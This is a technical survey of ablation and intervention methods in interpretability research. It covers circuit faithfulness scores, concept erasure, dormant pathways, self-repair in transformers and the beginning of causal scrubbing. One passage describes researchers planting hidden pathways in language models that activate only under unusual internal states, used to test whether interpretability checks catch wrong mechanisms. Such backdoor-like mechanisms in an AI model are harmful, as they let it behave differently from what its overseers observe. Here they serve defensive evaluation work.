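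Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Any such method amounts to drawing constants at random, and their average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage must therefore come from what the replacement adds. For the median head or block in GPT-2 on the name task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of what the usual methods measured was spoofing, the harm done by false or incoherent information.

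This makes optimal ablation a good way to measure how much a model depends on a part's output varying with the input. However, it can give a score of zero to a part whose output is essential but constant, because the search can find an equivalent constant.

### Scores for circuits

A circuit is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that researchers say performs a task. To test one, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the output survives. On the name task, the usual measure is the logit gap, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

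faithfulness score = 100% × (gap with only the circuit intact ÷ gap in the full model)

A score of 100% means the circuit alone prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does. Above 100%, the circuit's preference for the right name is stronger than the full model's, and below 0%, the circuit prefers the wrong name. The researchers who found the circuit for this task in GPT-2 reported 87% after replacing the heads outside it with averages at all positions except those the circuit specifies.

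Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%. Scores were much higher when they cut connections instead of whole heads. When they cut connections only at the specified positions, which best matches the original claim about the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position instead of only the specified ones. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average, and it depended on which name came first.

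The original study averaged the gaps over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 4 ÷ 4.1, or 98%. The second averages 75% and 1,000% and gives 538%. On real prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and a reader could not tell this from the 87% score.

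Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections at certain positions should test those connections at those positions. But the best replacement value depends on what they want the circuit to explain. Zeros are suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, because zeros remove that too. Averages are better if the circuit should explain only which name the model picks.

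Miller and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs to the correct circuit if ablation replaces its values with zeros, which destroys the positions, but not if ablation resamples them from another input, which has the same positions. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they were fully correct when the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

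A circuit score therefore says little unless the researchers also report how they did the ablation, and scores from different methods aren't comparable.

### Removing a direction

Heads and neurons are convenient to ablate, but a concept may not be confined to a single head or neuron. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several concepts, often unrelated ones. Ablating such a neuron removes part of each concept. Researchers therefore often look for a concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons.

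If *h* is the network's state and *v* is a direction of length 1, the tester can remove the concept by projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how far the state *h* extends along the direction *v*. If *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*v*, or (1.2, 1.6), from *h* gives a new state of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. This is zero ablation of one direction. The tester could instead set the amount along *v* to its average or to its value on another input.

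One projection may not fully remove a concept, because other directions can also carry it. In iterative erasure, the tester trains a simple classifier to predict the concept from the network's states, projects out the directions it uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The tester repeats this until the newest classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

### Amnesic probing

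In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used iterative erasure to find out which grammatical concepts BERT, a Google language model from 2018, uses to predict words. They first trained a classifier to check that they could read each concept from BERT's final states. Then they erased the concept, passed the altered states to the layer that predicts words, and measured how accurate the predictions were.

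"Amnesic Probing," which erases a concept by removing directions from a model's hidden states, uses two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any change that large might reduce accuracy. In the second, the tester attaches the correct label to each erased state and retrains the final layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure removed something besides the concept.

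The table gives their results in percent. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (It could see each word in the input here, so the task was easy.)

| Concept | Classifier accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
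| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The classifiers could detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six concepts, how well a classifier could detect a concept was essentially unrelated to how much removing it affected BERT's predictions. So a concept can be detectable in a model's states even if the model doesn't use it at that point. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

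The result was less clear when the words BERT had to predict were hidden, which is closer to how BERT learned. Erasing the phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. For grammatical relations, erasure and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67%, so by the study's rule there was no evidence that BERT used them.

The first row of the table also looks doubtful. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from BERT's states, which have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many at random did nearly as much harm, and giving the label back didn't fully restore accuracy. *LEACE* (2023) raises the same objection, that it is hard to attribute the damage to the concept when a method removes hundreds of dimensions.

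Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three concepts in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With iterative erasure, removing random directions this time did more damage than erasing the concept in two of the three cases. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, which runs from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the concept.

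Both methods passed the controls. For fine-grained parts of speech, they removed 45 directions instead of 765. Word accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while random removal left it near 94%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the loss is 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study. Most of the original loss probably came from other information that the erasure also removed.

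### Correlated concepts

Even a precise method can remove too much if two concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a layer stores two numbers about the person in a biography. The first is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Half the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses, and 80% of the men are surgeons. The average state is then (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men, so the direction from one average to the other points partly along the occupation axis.

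Projecting out this direction changes the state of a female nurse from (1, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.29). A later part of the model that reads only the occupation now gets 0.29 instead of 1, so the output may change a lot even though the model never used gender.

The two controls may not reveal that erasing gender also weakened the occupation signal. Removing a few random directions from a space with hundreds of dimensions would barely affect that signal, so it would do little harm. When the tester gives the gender label back and retrains the final layer, the layer can learn to amplify the weakened occupation signal, so accuracy recovers and the erasure looks precise. It would help to also retrain the layer without the label and compare the results.

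The same projection also fails to erase gender. Women and men now have the same average state, but a male nurse ends up at (−0.71, 1.18), so among nurses an occupation value of 0.29 means a woman and 1.18 means a man. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to linear erasure in general, because a more flexible classifier can often still recover the concept. If the output doesn't change after such an erasure, the model may still be getting the information.

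One study examined models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Deleting words like "she" from the texts wasn't enough to remove gender information, because a model trained on the edited texts could still predict gender with over 90% accuracy. The study's method splits the model's last state into components, measures how much each one matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation, and removes those that matter much more for gender. This shows the trade-off between removing gender information and predicting occupation accurately. But the method retrains the occupation classifier afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the original model used gender.

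### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the states of a language model as a sum of directions. It has a large stock of directions but uses only a few for any one state. Researchers call these directions features and often label them with a concept, such as "French text". The sum never matches the state perfectly, so there is a remainder *e*:

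*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's strength in this state. (Most autoencoders also add a constant, which doesn't matter here.) To ablate the first feature, the tester sets *f*₁ to zero. Zero is a more natural value here than for an attention head, because most features are zero on most inputs.

The tester then has to decide what to do with the remainder. One option is to leave it out and give the model only the autoencoder's sum, without the first feature. This removes both the feature and the remainder, which the model may have been using. Grant and colleagues found that states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder differ measurably from the model's normal ones, even before anyone ablates a feature. A tester who chooses this option should therefore compare the output with a run on the full sum, not with the original run.

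The other option is to subtract *f*₁*d*₁ from the original state. This seems the better default because it changes only the feature, but the result may still contain some of the concept. If the state extends 5 units along "French text" and the autoencoder accounts for only 4, one unit remains after the ablation and the measured effect is too small.

### Normally dormant pathways

Testers can also search for a direction by its effect. In distributed alignment search, they choose a kind of information, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. They then use gradient descent to find a direction along which copying the amount from one input to another changes the answer as if that information had changed. Finding such a direction does not by itself prove that the model stores the information there.

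Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the conclusion can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant (always zero). Only the third copies the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the hidden state's component along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ with its value from a run on 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, but the signal came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant one, which never happens in normal use.

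A similar case occurs in GPT-2 on the name task, inside a block that earlier work had considered unimportant. Copying the whole block's values from a sentence with the names in the other order didn't push the model toward the wrong name, and even raised the logit gap by 8%. But copying along one direction inside the block, found by the search, removed 46.7% of the gap. When the part of this direction with no connection to the output was removed, the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the running total just after that layer passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

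Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third unit of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine pathway. Part of this direction is disconnected too, because moving along that part changes *h*₂ and *h*₃ in ways that cancel out in the output. With that part removed, copying from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit also fails the check. They argue that such directions reflect how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

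They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Copying along the direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The share of the gap removed can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap is gone, but the right name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three such directions together would be enough to change it.

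Wu and colleagues show that the check can't serve as a general test for false pathways, but their reply doesn't explain away the contrast between the whole block and one direction inside it. Copying the whole block is the better guide to what the model does on ordinary sentences, because the block really produces those values together. Copying the single direction shows what the network can do in a state that a tester has constructed.

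### When off-distribution states mislead

Grant and colleagues divide off-distribution states into harmless and harmful ones. A state is harmless if it differs from normal only in directions that don't affect the rest of the network, like the first unit in the example above. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. It can also cause a change that appears only in cases that weren't tested. Whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the output can still matter for a claim about one layer. Grant and colleagues recommend that testers report how far an intervention moves the network's states from normal and repeat the intervention in varied contexts.

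However, distance from normal states isn't a reliable warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test sentence but can become active when an intervention pushes the network into an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway.

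Liu and Chen tried to identify which of the interventions that got this answer did so by the wrong route, using the distance between the altered state and its nearest normal neighbor. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were below chance because the wrong-route interventions tended to be closer to normal. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the state alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

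To examine what happens after the intervention, they instead rerun the model while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove single neurons outside their usual range. It often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases.

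The planted pathways also provide evidence about the dispute over dormant pathways. When a pathway that drove neurons outside their normal range was available on the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mostly on that pathway. This supports Makelov and colleagues' worry about searching for a direction by its effect. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on choosing singular or plural verbs depended on such neurons. They call these only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right mechanism in an unmodified model.

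The low numbers for the other models don't prove that dormant pathways are rare. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on planted pathways whose neurons all stayed within range, it caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-route successes.

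## Redundancy and compensation inside networks

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, an ablation may not measure what a part contributed, because the rest of the network keeps running and can compensate for the removal. In a real network, unlike in the small systems, nobody knows in advance which parts can replace which others. If the output barely changes, we can't tell from that alone whether the removed part had a duplicate, later parts made up for its absence, or it never mattered.

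### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers often discuss redundancy using the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a glass bottle. Mueller applies this example to neural networks. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle. The max system is an instance of this. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

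Lewis's original test implies that nobody broke the bottle. He later proposed asking whether a change in the cause would change how or when the effect happens. Suzy's throw counts as a cause under this test because the bottle would have broken slightly later without it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that removes the suspected cause while keeping some facts as they actually were. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. For rocks that hit together, Halpern and Pearl's original definition also lets us suppose that Billy didn't throw, and then the outcome depends on Suzy.

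A tester can hold later parts of a network at their original values during a removal, or remove a suspected duplicate first.

The best-known case of preemption in a network comes from the name task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small finishes the sentence about Mary and John. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group uses this to keep a third group, the name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the model's confidence in "Mary". The researchers guessed that this limits the penalty when the model is wrong. They also found backup name movers, which don't normally copy the name in this task but start to do so when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

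Here the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backups to Billy. Mueller writes that an ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensated fully, the ablation would miss both, because removing either one alone would leave the output unchanged.

Overdetermination can arise in a network when a signal levels off. Suppose a later neuron's activity can't rise above 1, and either of two earlier neurons can bring it to 0.95. Removing one of them lowers the activity from 1 to only 0.95, so a tester who ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both. The two neurons needn't have the same function in other contexts. In Mueller's example, one detects geography terms and the other political terms, and both help a later part predict the names of countries. They look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions,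 but a more varied set could reveal the difference.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several parts act at the same time and each is sufficient on its own. Parts' contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. But partial redundancy is common, and researchers can often delete many of a network's weights without much loss in performance. Partial redundancy could also bias the results of single removals. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a tester who removes one part at a time will keep missing the more redundant kinds.

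### Removing parts together

To measure how far two parts cover for each other, the tester removes them separately and then together:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing *a* − effect of removing *b*

In the system where *y* = 3*a* + *b*, the interaction is zero. In the max system it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in the min system, where the output requires both parts, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the compensating system, where *y* = *a* + *b* and *b* = 1 − 0.7*a*, removing either part alone has an effect of 0.3 and removing both has an effect of 1.3. The interaction is 0.7, the amount *b* rises when *a* is removed. A positive interaction shows that one part can make up for the loss of another, but the tester still has to measure the surviving part to tell redundancy from compensation.

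Testing every combination of components is practical for two components but not for a whole network. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but they also form about 3.8 trillion groups of eight and more than 10⁴³ groups of all sizes.

Mueller suggests shortcuts such as removing the parts already known to matter and then looking for new ones, or building up a group greedily by adding whichever part does the most further damage when removed. Mueller also suggests switching parts on in cases where they are normally inactive, and counting a part as a cause if removing it weakens the behavior or adding it produces the behavior. In the max system, switching parts on finds both, while greedy removal cannot choose a first part because removing either one alone does no damage.

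### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn the idea of removing what is known and looking again into a score. The tester supplies a set *S* of parts that are known to matter, and the method scores every other part *u*:

score of *u* = size of *u*'s effect with *S* removed − size of *u*'s effect with *S* in place

The size of an effect is how much the model's predictions for the next word change, with more weight on words it had given high probability, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The subtraction distinguishes parts that become important without the known part from parts that were always important. In the max system with *a* as the known part, *b* scores 1 − 0 = 1, while an irrelevant part scores 0. If *y* = 3*a* + *b*, *b* also scores 0, because removing *b* has the same effect whether or not *a* is there.

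Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed part by part on the intact model can always tell a completely dormant backup from a useless part, because the two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. They also prove that the change in a part *u*'s effect when a set of parts *S* is ablated includes all of *u*'s interactions with *S*, even those involving many parts at once, so the tester gets their total without testing every subset. With the three main name movers as *S*, 141 heads remain in GPT-2 Small. Scoring them takes two evaluations each plus two shared ones, or 284 in all.

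Removing the three name movers lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

The score was good at identifying these backups. Given one documented backup and one other head, both chosen at random, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method that used only the intact model, and 76% for ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction.

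Gong and colleagues also ran a matched control. Out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 most like the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt the task and changed the output. With one of these sets as *S*, the score ranked the backups higher only 40% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. Comparable damage elsewhere in the network therefore doesn't lead the score to rank the backups higher.

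To test whether the high-scoring heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This removed a further 0.90 of the logit gap, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. Heads outside the documented list evidently compensate too.

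Other results were weaker. When Gong and colleagues removed the top eight heads along with the name movers, the logit gap differed by 0.99 from the gap after removing the documented backups. They call this a close match, but removing eight random heads gave a difference of 1.24. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores correlated positively with directly measured compensation in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method does well on the circuit whose backups researchers had already documented, but so far it poorly predicts how much other parts compensate.

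It also needs a starting set. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, and removing them one at a time identifies neither, the tester has nothing to put in *S*.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behavior in Chinchilla 7B, a language model they had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this behavior, though it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

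In one study, researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of the replacement on that logit. Because removing a layer might also disrupt later layers that use its output, they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but the total effect was smaller in most cases.

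Two processes compensated for the loss. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more. When layer 18 was ablated, layer 20 took over part of its role. This effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The second process occurred in the late MLP layers, which process each text position separately. These layers often reduce the logit of the model's top answer, and they reduce it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer is removed. In the middle layers, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers suppressing the answer less.

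McGrath and colleagues describe the two processes with tiny models in which *y* = *x* + *f*, and *x* normally equals the input *u*. In self-repair, *f* is 0 as long as *x* has its normal value and becomes *u* if anything changes *x*. Removing *x* therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though *x* normally produces all of it. In erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so *x* never affects the output and removing it changes nothing.

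A spare that is used only after damage seems wasteful, since nobody ablates a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor networks that can compensate. They also point out that compensation makes it unclear whether an output should be attributed to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the parts that would have produced it otherwise. They suggest that Halpern's work on causation could help. By the test of keeping facts fixed, the layer is a cause, because removing it lowers the output when the spare is kept inactive.

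### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text and after ablating individual heads. They define it as a difference between two changes:

self-repair = change in the output − change in the ablated part's direct effect

The output here is the logit of the correct next word. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to this logit, and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

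In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated passages. They also tested models of other sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated for the ablated head. Self-repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had some effect. It also varied widely for the same head. It could be near zero on one token and larger than the lost contribution on another, in which case the ablated model did better. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between what the head contributed and what the model lost without it.

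Part of the self-repair comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. If a removed head was pushing the same way as the rest of the network, the total shrinks, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If the ablated head is the only thing that changes before this step, then:

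change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

*S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other part of the network responded to the removal.

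Rushing and Nanda confirmed this in Pythia-160M. Only this division follows the heads in the model's last layer, and ablating those heads still produced self-repair. Zero-ablating one of them sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping. Across models, they estimate that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They warn that this figure is imprecise, because the percentages were so erratic that they had to cap them between 0 and 100.

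Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract a head. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, zeroing the head also stops the subtraction. The net loss is 0.3*x*, and self-repair is 0.7*x*. A few neurons often account for much of this. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in a layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Which neurons matter depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the words where one head showed the most self-repair.

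Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair in models was purposeful, but came to suspect that much of it may be a side effect of putting a network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. They also discuss a more general explanation, in which perhaps each layer improves on a running guess at the next word and several heads can do the same job. The first head to detect that the job is needed would do it and leave a signal that it is done. If that signal were missing, the next head would do the job. In support of this, backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so in the name task when they receive the state that the name movers normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

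Ablation can usually still find the most important parts of a circuit when self-repair is incomplete. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effects. Rushing and Nanda expect mistakes mainly about borderline parts. Incomplete self-repair is a bigger problem for a tester who wants to measure how much a part contributed, because the measured effect may be too small.

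### Ablations as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. On their account, later parts of the network constantly oppose a signal, and this opposition stops when the signal is removed.

One study asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the study calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

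Suppose a core neuron has the activation *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2, and the contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. An ablation that sets the neuron to the value *v* gives it a dose:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its original value, and a dose of −1 gives it its partner's value. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it favors neither verdict. The dose, λ, is the distance from the midpoint in units of half the contrast.

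Zero ablation can give very different doses depending on the two activations. If they are 2 and −1, the midpoint is 0.5 and the contrast is −3, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 0.5/(−3) = −1/3, a mild push toward the partner. If they are 2 and 1.8, the midpoint is 1.9 and the contrast is −0.2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 1.9/(−0.2) = −19, far outside the natural range of −1 to 1. If the 2 came from a true statement, a tester trying to remove the signal for "true" has added a huge signal for "false".

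Mean ablation has the same problem. If the neuron's average over all statements is 0.5, the second pair gets a dose of −14. In the real data, the strongest dose was about 5 in either direction. Resampling from another statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1, which changes almost nothing, while resampling from the opposite kind gives a dose near −1. The average dose over many draws may be close to 0 even though hardly any single dose is. With all three methods, the data determine the dose, and the tester usually doesn't know what it was.

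Ahmad and colleagues then chose the dose themselves and measured how later parts of the network responded. The parts were single neurons or fixed directions, and they chose ones whose output raises or lowers words like "true" and "wrong". At each dose, they replaced a part's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the corresponding dose. The part's contribution is how much this reduces the model's preference for the right verdict. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

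contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the part contributes at the neutral dose, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A part with a positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a relay, while a part with a negative γ opposes the signal and is called a counterweight. The small compensating system has the same form. If *a* is 1 on one input and −1 on its partner, the dose λ equals *a*, and *b* = 1 − 0.7λ is a counterweight with a slope of −0.7.

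One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, is a neuron linked to the word "wrong". Its contributions, summed over true and false statements, normally lowered the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 logits. When the core took its partner's value, the neuron raised that preference by 1.1 logits. Someone who had only removed the core might have concluded that a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 parts that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The proportions may differ among parts chosen another way. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The out-of-sample *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

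The match between the core's output weights and the later part's input weights also partly predicted the strength of a slope, though not its sign, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82. The same kind of response appeared in versions of the models that had been through only the first stage of training, so later training as assistants didn't create it.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the running total the way deleting a head often does.

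In a second test, Ahmad and colleagues returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small and changed the dose of two name movers. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The strongest was a negative name mover, a head that normally suppresses "Mary". Its slope was −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Of the other three heads, two were backups with no measurable response, and the third had a curved response. That response became linear when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the strongest counterweight along with the name movers.

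### Standing opposition or a reaction to damage

A network with fixed weights cannot detect damage as such, because each part simply computes its output from whatever it receives. The dispute is therefore about how a later part's output depends on the removed part. The later part may counteract every change in the removed part's output, including the small changes that occur in normal use, or it may be a backup that stays inactive across the normal range and becomes active only outside it.

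In the compensating system, substituting for *b* gives *y* = 1 + 0.3*a*, so when *a* varies across inputs, the output varies by only 0.3 times as much. The total effect of 0.3 therefore correctly measures how much the output depends on *a*. Calling the other 0.7 "hidden" by the ablation is misleading, because *b* cancels it on every input. An explanation that includes *a* but leaves out *b* is incomplete even for the intact network.

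For a spare, by contrast, the direct effect is the better measure. In the self-repair model of McGrath and colleagues, the output always equals *x* in normal use, and *f* contributes only after the ablation. The total effect of zero therefore gives no information about how the network produced its answer.

Researchers who have looked for standing opposition have found good evidence of it. The late blocks in Chinchilla and the neurons found by Rushing and Nanda opposed the answer before any ablation. Even the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small weren't fully dormant, since they contributed 0.57 to the logit gap while the name movers were intact.

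Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task, at the word right after "Answer:", and the name task in a small model. Their predictions at 0.5 and −0.5 fall between doses they had already used, so other smooth curves might fit as well. Outside the natural range, where many ordinary ablations land, the responses level off and are no longer linear. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation put one of the two name movers outside that range on 40% of the sentence pairs.

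They also accept that some parts may be inactive in normal use and become active only after an ablation. The two backup heads that didn't respond are possible examples. Ahmad and colleagues changed two name movers and left a third intact, while Gong and colleagues removed all three. A head that compensates only when all three are removed would show no response in the first experiment but look like a backup in the second. Changing all three in small steps within their normal range, and then removing them, would show whether these heads respond gradually or only after the removal.

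## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation at once

Most of the tests so far remove what an explanation cites and look for a change. In causal scrubbing, the tester instead scrambles everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then checks whether the network still behaves as before. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts.

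Circuit tests already work partly this way, since they ablate everything outside the circuit. But they check only which parts matter, not what those parts do. In causal scrubbing, researchers also state what information a part carries, then scramble all the other information in that part. They do all the scrambling in a single run, so one redundant part can't compensate for the loss of another, as it can when researchers remove parts one at a time.

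### Two graphs and a map

To run the test, the researchers have to turn their explanation into a formal hypothesis, which consists of three things:

- *G* is the network drawn as a graph. Each node is a computation, such as an attention head, and arrows show which results feed into which later computations. *G* also contains the right answer and the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is.
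- *I* is a graph that people can understand. Its nodes compute simple features of the input, such as whether a number is even.
- *c* is a map that pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*. If an arrow connects two nodes in *I*, an arrow must also connect their partners in *G*.

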